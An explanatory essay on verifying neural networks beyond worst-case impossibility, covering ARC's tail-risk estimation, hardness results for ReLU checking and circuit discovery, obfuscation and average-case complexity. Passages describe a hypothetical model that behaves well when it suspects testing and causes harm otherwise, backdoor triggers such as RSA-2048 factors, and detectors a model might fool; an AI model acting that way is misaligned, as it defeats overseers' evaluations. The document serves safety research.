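# Average-case and heuristic verification of neural networks as an answer to worst-case impossibility

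## What do worst case and typical case mean for a trained network?

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function does well on examples. Verification is the attempt to establish what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. For some ordinary software, engineers can do this with a proof that covers every possible input, and they would like to do the same for networks. But theorems from computability, complexity theory and cryptography show that no efficient method can settle such questions for every program or every network. Some researchers accept this limit and look for methods that work on the networks that training actually produces, and for explanations of a network's behaviour that fall short of proof but that an algorithm can still use.

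The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works to align future machine learning systems with human interests, has developed most of this programme. Its researchers currently try to use formal explanations of how a network computes its outputs to predict those outputs better than random testing can.

### A network, its inputs and a catastrophe detector

M_θ(x) denotes the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. M is the architecture, the fixed procedure for computing the output from the weights and the input. The simplest architecture, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), multiplies the input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed non-linear function to each entry of the result, and repeats. The non-linear function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Language models use a more complicated procedure, but each is still a fixed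 M with a particular θ.

An input distribution D assigns a probability to each possible input x. Sometimes D has an exact definition, such as uniformly random bits. The requests that people send to a chatbot have no such definition, and developers know their distribution only through examples. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists this difficulty among the programme's unfinished parts. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a partial remedy, in which a generative model turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals, and a classifier takes those pictures as input. The generator and classifier can then be treated as one larger network whose input is random bits.

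The last ingredient is a property to check. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* offers an example that will serve throughout. An AI engineering assistant M reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A detector C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is the expectation of C(M(x)) when x comes from D, and because C takes only the values 0 and 1, this expectation is simply the probability of a catastrophe. (If the assistant chooses its words partly at random, its random bits count as part of x.)

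Developers might not be able to run C on every suggestion, because C might be a whole group of AI systems that investigates each action at length and uses far more compute than running M. Blocking a bad suggestion could also be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe fallback. A real detector would make mistakes, and a capable model might learn to fool it, but we assume for now that C is right.

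### "Some input misbehaves" and "no input misbehaves"

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the question. It usually measures this work in the worst case. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) defines a machine's running time at length n as the maximum number of steps over all inputs of that length. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of n. The class NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate, a string that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the answer is "no", no string passes the check.

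The claim "some project description makes the assistant misbehave" is of the NP kind, as long as M and C run in polynomial time and the descriptions have bounded length. A verifier is an algorithm that takes the network, and perhaps a further string, and accepts or rejects a claim about the network. Here the further string is the certificate, which is the offending description. The verifier runs M and C once on that description and accepts if the detector outputs 1. This check is easy even though finding the description may be very hard.

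The safety claim is the opposite one, "no project description makes the assistant misbehave", and it belongs to coNP, the class of complements of NP questions. A single bad input refutes it, but it is not obvious what short string would prove it. Trying every input is infeasible, since a thousand-bit description has 2^1000 possible values. The standard example of a coNP question is whether a logical formula is true under all assignments to its variables. Theorists generally expect that NP and coNP differ, which, as Cook notes, is equivalent to saying that no formal proof system has short proofs for all such formulas. If they are right, some true claims of the form "no input misbehaves" have no short proof. No one has yet proved that NP and coNP differ. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 settled an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains,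 but left the original question open.

A case small enough to do by hand shows how these claims relate to the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the assistant misbehaves exactly when five yes-or-no details of the project, x₁ to x₅, satisfy the formula

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Answering "yes" for all five details satisfies the formula, so that answer is a certificate that some input misbehaves. Listing all 32 combinations shows that 20 satisfy the formula, so the failure rate under uniformly random details is 5/8. With three hundred details, the list would have 2^300 entries. Computing the rate exactly would also show whether it is zero, so counting the failures is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. ARC's formula comes from the same discussion in which its researchers concede that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard,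 meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

The research programme relies on advice, a looser kind of help for a verifier than a certificate. Advice is a string, written π, that points out structure in the object being examined. For example, suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends, for some complicated reason, on only the first ten. Advice stating this fact reduces the work of finding the circuit's average output from 2^100 runs to 1,024. An NP verifier would have to check the advice, but in ARC's main formulation the estimator may use it unchecked. How comfortable we should be with that depends on where the advice comes from.

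### Four places to put an average

A worst-case guarantee holds for every instance, including any that an adversary chooses. An average-case guarantee holds on average, or with high probability, over instances from a stated distribution. For a trained network, "every" can occur in four places, and researchers can weaken each separately.

The most familiar distinction between worst case and typical case concerns the inputs. "The assistant never triggers the detector" is a claim about every input x, while "the assistant triggers the detector less than once in a billion requests" is a claim about the average over an input distribution D. The second claim is weaker because it allows some failures and no longer applies if D changes.

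A method for estimating failure rates might be accurate for every choice of weights θ, or only on average over some distribution of θ. The theorems of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, are of the second kind, with each weight drawn independently from a normal distribution. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over random inputs. The error of this estimate is then averaged over networks. The distribution describes networks before training, and ARC's researchers say that treating a trained network as a random draw would produce a terrible estimate of how often it misbehaves.

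Training runs give a more relevant distribution over weights. Let T be a training algorithm and s its random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the random choices of data during training, so that θ = T(s). A guarantee can then hold on average over s. This is the closest thing to a formal account of a typical trained network, meaning one that an ordinary training run would produce, but it works only for a given T, and there is no agreed distribution over ways of training. The strength of the guarantee also depends on which training algorithms it covers. If it covers algorithms with unlimited computation, T can search for the worst weights, and a claim about the average over seeds becomes a claim about every θ.

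Finally, the distinction between worst case and typical case applies to the questions asked about a network. Suppose the network takes a second input c, a context, and each c defines its own question, such as how often the assistant fails on bridges or on chemical plants. ARC's researchers ask for accuracy on average over c. If there were only one question, fixed in advance, the advice could contain the answer, and the estimator could return it without analyzing the network. Requiring accuracy on every c would be too strong, because c might itself be a program for the network to run, and the advice, which cannot depend on c, would contain no information about that program's structure. An estimator can meet the average-case standard while being badly wrong about a few contexts, and those might be the ones somebody cares about.

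One guarantee can be worst-case in one of these respects and average-case in another. Take an MLP with n inputs, m hidden units and one output,

M(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + v_m·ReLU(w_m·x),

where each w_j is a list of n hidden weights, each v_j is a single output weight, and the entries of x are independent standard normal numbers. The average output works out as (v₁|w₁| + … + v_m|w_m|)/√(2π), with |w_j| the length of w_j. Now consider a lazy estimator that reads the output weights but ignores the hidden ones. It assumes that every w_j has length ℓ, the average length (very nearly 1) when the hidden weights are random draws with variance 1/n. For every choice of output weights with v₁² + … + v_m² = 1, its expected squared error over random hidden weights is about 1/(4πn), or 0.00008 with a thousand inputs. That guarantee is worst-case in the output weights and average-case in the hidden ones.

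The guarantee is also easy to break. Doubling all the hidden weights makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two. An adversary who sees the hidden weights and then sets each v_j in proportion to how far |w_j| departs from ℓ raises the expected squared error by a factor of m, to about 0.8 with ten thousand hidden units. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also adjusts the output weights with the hidden weights already in place. There is no reason to expect it to produce the adversary's values, but the guarantee does not exclude them. ARC's researchers have posed a harder problem of the same mixed form, with a second non-linear function at the output. The task is to match sampling for all output weights, on average over random hidden weights.

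### What sampling costs

Everyone now uses sampling, which means drawing N inputs from D, running M and C on each, and taking the fraction of runs on which the detector outputs 1. The expected squared error is the variance of C(M(x)) divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. (ARC's papers put N = 1/ε² and write the squared error as ε² times the variance.) This holds for every θ, even one chosen by an adversary, because the average is taken only over the inputs drawn. Sampling requires no knowledge of the network's structure, which makes it a demanding benchmark for any cleverer method. It is also currently the only option for large models. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, observes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that anyone who wants to know how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems has to run it and count.

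Random sampling estimates the probability of rare events poorly. If the assistant fails with a small probability p, the variance of C(M(x)) is almost exactly p. For p = 10⁻⁹ and a million runs, the typical error is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is small in absolute terms but thirty times larger than p. The tester nearly always sees a million harmless outputs and estimates p as zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the tester cannot tell from such a result whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. A billion runs produce one failure on average, but there is still a 37% chance of seeing none. Estimating p to within about 10% takes around 10¹¹ runs.

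Wu and Hilton had to do some of this computation to find the true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, of particular words or word fragments that three small language models might output. They ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each of eight input distributions. An output with probability 10⁻⁹ would still appear only about four times in that many runs. Their models had at most four layers, and their "detector" only compared two words. Running a leading model and checking it with a slow, deliberating C would take vastly more computation per input.

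Whether a failure this rare can be ignored depends on the scale of use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that deployed models now receive billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ means roughly one failure daily. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, call low-probability events under such use "eventual certainties". A model also spends much longer in deployment than in testing. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, ten million tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures, while ten billion uses produce about a hundred.

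The failure rate can also change after testing. Inputs that are rare under the test distribution can become common, especially when users search for them on purpose, as they do with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some triggers cannot be tested at all. ARC's researchers imagine a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers cannot write that input down, so no sample will include it, but the model would respond to it once someone published the factors.

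ARC worries most about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and does harm otherwise. Such a model would pass almost any sample of tests. But it would presumably sometimes mistake a test for real use, and ARC's researchers argue that these mistakes would give it a higher probability of catastrophe under the test distribution than a benign model has, even if both probabilities are far too small for sampling to distinguish. An estimate computed from the weights, without needing to observe a failure, might detect the difference, but it would still be an estimate over some distribution D. If the model can recognize an occasion for harm that has zero probability under the tester's D, the true probability of catastrophe under D can be zero, and a perfect estimator would return zero.

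## What do the impossibility results rule out?

A tester who cannot learn enough from samples might try analyzing the program or the weights instead. The impossibility theorems limit how well any method can do this across all programs or all networks. They show that hard cases exist but not that ordinary training produces them, so how much they should worry us depends on how their proofs construct those cases.

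### Rice's theorem, with and without a clock

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program computes. "Halts on every input" is a semantic property, while "contains an if-statement" is not. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for all programs whether they have a given semantic property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that either every program has it or none does.

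The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever halts on a given input. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm decides this correctly in every case. If such an algorithm H existed, someone could write a program D that reads the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when run on its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and halting if H outputs "runs forever". D would therefore halt on its own text exactly when H outputs that it runs forever, so H would be wrong about D.

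Now suppose somebody has a perfect checker for the property "this program sometimes suggests a catastrophic action". To find out whether a program P halts on an input w, take any program B that does sometimes suggest a catastrophe, and write a new program R. On every input x, R first runs P on w, throws the result away, and then runs B on x. If P halts, R behaves exactly like B. If P never halts, R never suggests anything. The checker's verdict on R would therefore settle whether P halts, and no algorithm can do that for every P and w. The argument works for any non-trivial semantic property. (If a program that runs forever has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property.)

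The theorem is about all programs, including contrived ones like R. One can still prove things about a particular program, and engineers often write programs in a way that makes such proofs easy. An automatic tool can also avoid the theorem's limits by allowing only one kind of error, for instance by raising an alarm whenever it fails to find a proof of safety.

Undecidability can also be avoided for neural networks because computing M_θ(x) takes a fixed number of steps. If the length of the input is limited too, a checker can try every input, so whether the network ever misbehaves is decidable. A time limit alone is not enough. Consider a program that, on an input of length n, runs P on w for n steps and misbehaves if P has halted by then. This program is fast on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves is still the halting problem. A language model with a fixed context window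 has limited input length, so the question is decidable for it. A model that can keep reading and writing an unlimited external memory is closer to a general program.

Trying every input takes exponential time, and a variant of Rice's construction suggests that no checker can do much better in general. In this variant, the program reads some extra input bits and evaluates a logical formula φ on them. If the bits satisfy φ, the program acts like B, and otherwise it acts like some harmless program. It therefore misbehaves on some input exactly when φ is satisfiable, so checking that it never misbehaves means checking that φ is unsatisfiable, which is coNP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time checker can be right about all such programs.

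### A logical formula inside a small network

Even the simple operations of an MLP can encode a formula. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which presented a solver for ReLU networks, argued that checking these networks is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found and repaired gaps in the proofs of both membership in NP and NP-hardness.

An instance of the problem consists of a ReLU network, linear constraints on its inputs and linear constraints on its outputs. The question is whether some permitted input produces an output that meets the output constraints. For a self-driving car, the question might be whether any sensor readings within the normal range make the network steer hard to the left.

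The five-variable formula from the previous section makes a good example of the encoding. It was

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

The method of Sälzer and Lange turns it into a network with five inputs between 0 and 1, a single hidden layer and one output:

y = |x₁ − ½| + … + |x₅ − ½| − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₄) − ReLU(x₂ + x₅ − x₃ − 1) − ReLU(x₄ − x₂ − x₅).

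Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, because |x − ½| = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), so the hidden layer has thirteen units. The absolute values add up to at most 5/2, which they reach only when every input is 0 or 1. Each of the other three terms corresponds to one clause of the formula. If 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no", the term is 1 when its clause is false and 0 when its clause is true. For example, ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₄) is 1 only when x₃ = 1 and x₁ = x₄ = 0, the only way to make the first clause false. The output therefore reaches 5/2 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. Answering "yes" to everything gives 5/2, while answering "yes" to x₃ alone gives 3/2.

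An algorithm that could decide, for every ReLU network, whether the output can reach a given value would thus also decide whether any formula of this kind is satisfiable. A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses needs only 1,600 hidden units, far fewer than a modern language model has.

Katz and colleagues had used a similar device to try to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it also allowed every value in between. They had also used the offending input as the certificate, without showing that a suitable input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of the active ReLUs, those that receive a positive number and pass it on. Given this list, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can, in polynomial time, find a suitable input or show that none exists.

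The new certificate also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. Our network has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns of active ReLUs, which a computer can check quickly, and the problem is solvable in polynomial time whenever the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound. Without such a bound, the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

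Practical networks easily meet these conditions, as Sälzer and Lange remark, but this only means that the conditions don't exclude hard cases. A trained network can have the same shape as the one above without containing a difficult formula. *Reluplex* itself worked on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and handled networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could analyze. Size has still limited such exact methods, and Sälzer and Lange observed in 2022 that none of the known algorithms scaled to the large networks in common use.

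The proof also depends on asking about single inputs. If we draw each input uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, the output equals 5/2 with probability zero, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Averaging over this distribution makes the problem trivial, but only because it gives zero probability to the inputs the proof is about. If the inputs are random bits instead, the probability is 5/8, and exact counting is again difficult for large formulas.

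### Finding the part that does the work

Even when we know how a network behaves, we may want to know how it produces that behaviour. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of neurons that accounts for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) formalised many versions of this search for MLPs and worked out how hard each one is.

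In a basic version of the problem, the task is to find at most u neurons in a network M that still produce the output M(x) for one input x when all the others are removed. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set a sufficient circuit and prove that finding one is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set takes one run of the network, but a network with 1,000 neurons has 2^1000 possible sets.

This version is local because the circuit has to match M only on x. In the global version it has to match M on every input, so a single run can't confirm a match. The global problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works for every input?" Theorists expect this class to be strictly harder than NP. In practice, programs called SAT solvers often find satisfying assignments for large formulas, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. One can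 efficiently translate the local problem into a formula for such a solver, but probably not the global one.

Other natural questions about circuits are no easier. For a single input, it is NP-complete to find a small set of neurons that changes the output when someone removes them, fixes their activations at a chosen value, or copies in their activations from another run. Finding a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit is NP-hard, even for a single input. Counting the sufficient circuits is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. All of these searches remain hard in shallow networks.

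Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and ones that can get within any percentage we choose. They also rule out efficient algorithms that find the smallest sufficient circuit with high probability, or on all but a small number of instances. All these results assume standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

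This last result is much weaker than a claim about typical networks. The theorems behind it apply only to algorithms whose number of errors grows polynomially with the size of the instance, while the number of possible instances grows exponentially. An algorithm could therefore make far more errors than that and still succeed on almost every instance.

Some useful questions have efficient algorithms. Neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another can be found by checking each neuron in turn. Deciding whether the output for a given input stays the same no matter which k neurons are removed from a set H is coNP-complete in general. But the running time grows exponentially only with the size of H, so a set of 20 neurons needs at most about a million runs of the network.

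Adolfi and colleagues also propose quasi-minimal circuits, in which at least one neuron is known to be necessary but others may not be, whereas a minimal circuit contains only necessary neurons. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input is easy. We remove the neurons of M one at a time, in any order, until the output changes, which must happen at some point if the full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, as is normally the case. The neurons present just before that last removal form a quasi-minimal circuit, and the neuron just removed is the one known to be necessary. This takes at most one run per neuron. It does not guarantee a minimal circuit, because removing one neuron can break the behaviour while also removing a second restores it.

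Popular tools for circuit discovery also work by removing one component at a time and leaving it out if that makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that these tools in effect find quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why the circuits often look right on the test data but contain unnecessary parts, or stop matching the network on other inputs. A follow-up, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

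All these hardness results are about the worst network of a given size. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they judge that the experimental evidence so far is against it, because existing tools often disagree with one another and often find circuits that fail to reproduce the network's behaviour. This seems to me fairly weak evidence about the problem itself, since a poor search method can fail on an easy problem too.

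### Networks that are unreadable by design

The proofs so far work by hiding a hard problem inside a particular program or network. Cryptographers have a more general procedure that makes any program hard to read. From here on, "circuit" means what it does in cryptography, a program made of AND, OR and NOT gates.

An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, is an efficient randomized algorithm that takes a circuit C and returns a circuit iO(C) with the same output on every input. In addition, if C₀ and C₁ have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁). Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, make this precise with an algorithm A that receives an obfuscated circuit and outputs 0 or 1. For every efficient A, the difference

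|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. For example, "a and (b or c)" computes the same function as "(a and b) or (a and c)". If we add an idle gate to the shorter circuit so that the sizes match, nobody can efficiently tell from the obfuscated version which of the two we started with.

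*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple obfuscator that works but is far too slow. Given a circuit C, it searches through all circuits of the same size that compute the same function and outputs the first in alphabetical order. It therefore turns two circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size and function into the same circuit, which removes every trace of how each was written. An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) achieves nearly the same effect without the search. In general, no obfuscator can achieve the stronger goal of revealing nothing about a program beyond what one could learn by running it on chosen inputs.

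We can convert an obfuscated circuit, gate by gate, into a ReLU network of similar size, because on inputs of 0 and 1, "not a" is 1 − a and "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1). Anyone can also translate the network back, so its weights contain the same information as the obfuscated circuit.

Suppose C₀ is an engineering assistant in which one part calculates the loads on a bridge and another compares them with a safety code. C₁ is a tangled program of the same size that always gives the same answers. If an efficient algorithm could find the two parts in the network made from C₀ but not in the network made from C₁, it could tell the two networks apart, which contradicts the definition. An efficient algorithm given the finished weights can still run the network and observe its behaviour, but it cannot learn anything about the network's internal organization that would distinguish it from any other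 program of that size with the same behaviour.

The definition of iO covers only programs that agree on every input, so the difference it hides could never cause a catastrophe by itself. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect.

iO is also more troubling than NP-completeness because its hardness is not confined to rare instances. The guarantee holds for every pair of equivalent circuits, and the average is over the obfuscator's own random bits, so a typical output of the obfuscator is unreadable. Gradient descent is a very different process, and nobody has shown that it obfuscates anything. But if the training algorithm T may be any efficient procedure, it could train a network normally and obfuscate it as a last step. A method that reads only the finished weights would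 then fail on average over seeds, and not just on a few unlucky ones.

iO does not rule out a short explanation. The original circuit C and the obfuscator's random bits are excellent advice for a verifier. The verifier can rerun the obfuscator on C with those bits, confirm that it produces the same unreadable network, and conclude that the network computes the same function as C. An efficient reader cannot recover this explanation from the weights, which is one reason to collect explanations during training, while the information is still available.

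### How secure is obfuscation?

All this depends on whether efficient iO exists. Researchers proposed candidates from 2013 onwards, and others broke many of them. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) reports that Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

Two of the assumptions are about solving linear equations with errors. In learning with errors (LWE), every equation has a small error, while in learning parity with noise (LPN), a few equations have large errors and the rest are exact. A third assumption concerns bilinear maps, a tool from number theory. The last is that a function can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, even if each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

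Later work reduced the four assumptions to three, according to *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025). These constructions still use bilinear maps, which a large quantum computer could break. Several groups have tried to avoid this by building iO from lattices, the high-dimensional grids behind LWE. Their assumptions give the attacker hints about the noisy equations, and cryptanalysts had found attacks or counterexamples for all the simple ones that Hsieh and colleagues reviewed. The paper proposes a new assumption that avoids the known weaknesses.

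Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, showed that, given LWE, to build iO it is enough to obfuscate functions whose outputs look random. Cryptographers can also obfuscate programs with inputs of any length, but two obfuscated programs are guaranteed to be indistinguishable only when a certain weak system of arithmetic can prove the originals equivalent. Earlier constructions of this kind needed iO for circuits with subexponential security. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, gave the first that needs only polynomial security, a weaker requirement, together with other standard assumptions.

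Four papers that Anthropic released in late November 2026 give little reason to doubt the construction of Jain and colleagues, whose LWE assumption concerns unstructured lattices. One of the papers, all of which Anthropic produced with unreleased Claude models, contains a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices faster when the keys are very large. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan as saying that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic became less confident in structured lattices over the long term, but the other three papers made it more confident in unstructured ones.

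The security of iO against ordinary computers has a solid theoretical basis. But iO is far too slow to use, and nobody could obfuscate a large language model with it today. For now it limits what a general theory of verification can guarantee, but has little bearing on the networks that companies deploy.

### Where each result leaves room

None of these theorems involves a distribution over ordinary training runs. The next section discusses a separate question, whether hard problems stay hard on random instances.

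| Theorem | What it quantifies over | Escape |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Every program, with no limit on inputs or running time | Limit both; allow the answer "unknown"; write programs that are easy to prove safe |
| coNP-hardness with a time limit | Every program with bounded inputs and running time | Estimate a failure rate roughly instead of proving that it is zero |
| NP-completeness of ReLU checking (Sälzer and Lange) | Every ReLU network and every set of linear constraints; asks about any single input | Few ReLUs; structure in a particular network; averages over inputs |
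| Hardness of circuit discovery (Adolfi and colleagues) | Every MLP, for one given input (local) or all inputs (global) | Quasi-minimal circuits; small sets of candidate neurons; structure special to trained networks |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation (Jain and colleagues) | Every pair of equivalent circuits of equal size and every efficient reader, on average over the obfuscator's random bits | Advice from the original program or from training; networks that nobody has obfuscated |

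## When are typical instances of a hard problem easier?

Chip designers routinely check the satisfiability of logical formulas with millions of variables, although the problem is NP-complete. It is reasonable to hope that trained networks will also be easier to verify than the worst case suggests, but this depends on the distribution of instances. Complexity theorists have found some distributions on which hard problems become easy and others on which they stay hard.

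### What "easy on average" means

Leonid Levin founded a theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s, which *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) surveys. The theory's basic object is a distributional problem, a pair (L, D) of a yes-or-no problem L and a distribution D over its inputs.

It is surprisingly awkward to say when an algorithm is efficient for such a pair. Suppose it takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. If the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, the expected number of steps is only about n² + 1. But on a machine that needs the square of that number of steps, the expected number rises above 2ⁿ, and a change of machine should not matter that much. Levin's definition, in an equivalent form, instead requires some constant c > 0 such that for every T

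Pr[more than T steps] ≤ poly(n)/Tᶜ,

where poly(n) is a fixed polynomial. Slow inputs may exist, but the slower they are, the rarer they must be. Squaring the number of steps only halves c.

An algorithm with a strict time limit can fail in two ways. An errorless algorithm never gives a wrong answer but may output "don't know" on a small fraction of inputs. A heuristic algorithm always answers but may be wrong on a small fraction. The difference matters a lot for safety. If one network in a million from some training process has a hidden trigger, a checker that outputs "safe" without reading the weights is wrong only on that network, so it is an excellent heuristic algorithm. An errorless checker would have to output "unsafe" or "don't know" for that network. ARC's theorems about average squared error are closer to the heuristic standard.

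The choice of D matters even more. Requiring an algorithm to do well on average over every distribution is as demanding as requiring it to do well in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a proof by Li and Vitányi that uses a single distribution favouring strings with short descriptions. "The first string of length n on which this algorithm fails" is a short description, so that string has probability at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. If the algorithm's probability of failure is below this bound, it cannot fail on any string of length n.

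Theorists usually avoid this by considering only samplable distributions, those that some efficient randomized algorithm can generate. Trained networks meet this condition, since θ = T(s) is the output of a training algorithm on a random seed. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that if one rather artificial NP problem is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution. A "training algorithm" could draw a random instance of an NP problem and write it into the weights. So if checking whether a network ever misbehaves were easy on average for every efficient T, all of NP would be easy on average.

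### Which world do we live in?

Nobody knows whether NP problems are easier on average than in the worst case. Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five worlds consistent with what theorists can prove. In Algorithmica, P = NP or something nearly as good holds. In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. In Pessiland, hard instances are easy to generate, but nobody can generate a hard instance together with its solution, so there are no one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) and no cryptography. Minicrypt has one-way functions but no public-key encryption, and Cryptomania has both.

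Settling for the average case instead of the worst case would work in general if we lived in Heuristica. But if the assumptions behind obfuscation in the previous section, such as learning with errors, are true, we live in Cryptomania, where some samplable distributions of instances are hard. Any success with trained networks must then come from something special about ordinary training.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not exclude Heuristica. To exclude it, theorists would have to show that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that, under standard assumptions, a common type of reduction cannot show this. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier progress on the same question for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class that includes NP and Σ₂ᵖ. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021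 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, each can be solved in the worst case in 2^O(n/log n) steps, slightly better than brute force. Lowering this bound to a polynomial would exclude the hierarchy's version of Heuristica. Goldberg and colleagues show that doing so is equivalent to relating two versions of the problem of estimating the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string. They also show that no proof can succeed if it would still work when every algorithm could call an arbitrary extra subroutine in one step, as many proofs in complexity theory would.

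### The simplex method and a little noise

A theorem explains the gap between the simplex method's worst-case and practical running times. The method solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow, improving the objective as it goes. On contrived programs, its usual versions visit exponentially many corners, yet in practice the method is nearly always fast. Averaging over random programs would not explain this well, because real programs do not look random.

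Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, therefore combined the two kinds of analysis. Let T(x) be the running time on a linear program x, scaled to a standard size. The smoothed complexity is

max over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where g is random Gaussian noise and σ is its size. An adversary chooses the program, and then noise blurs it slightly. Spielman and Teng proved that this quantity is polynomial in the size of the program and 1/σ. In a later overview with the same main title, they compare it to the highest peak that remains in a plot of the running time after blurring. The method's bad inputs are therefore isolated, with fast ones all around them. Real data usually contain some measurement error, so the assumption about noise is plausible. According to *Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* (2018), the best bound at that time for d variables and n constraints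 was O(d²√(log n)·σ⁻² + d⁵(log n)^1.5).

Similar theorems cover the k-means clustering method and a popular method for improving travelling-salesman tours. But smoothing does not make every problem easy. If a problem consists of choosing yes or no for each of many items, with random noise in the values, it has a smoothed polynomial algorithm only if some algorithm solves it quickly whenever the numbers involved are small.

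I doubt that adding noise to the weights would make verification easier in the same way. A ReLU network can round its intermediate values back to 0 or 1 at every layer, as digital electronics does, and small enough changes to the weights then don't affect what it computes. An obfuscated program implemented this way would stay unreadable after such noise was added.

### Random 3-SAT

The difficulty of random logical formulas changes with the ratio of clauses to variables. Each formula has m clauses, each containing three of n variables chosen at random, and each chosen variable is negated with probability ½. Any given assignment satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. With 300 variables and 3,000 clauses, this is less than 10⁻⁸³. Fewer clauses are enough to rule out satisfying assignments in most cases. *Witness of unsatisfiability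 for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) gives a threshold of about 4.267n clauses, just above which almost every large formula is unsatisfiable.

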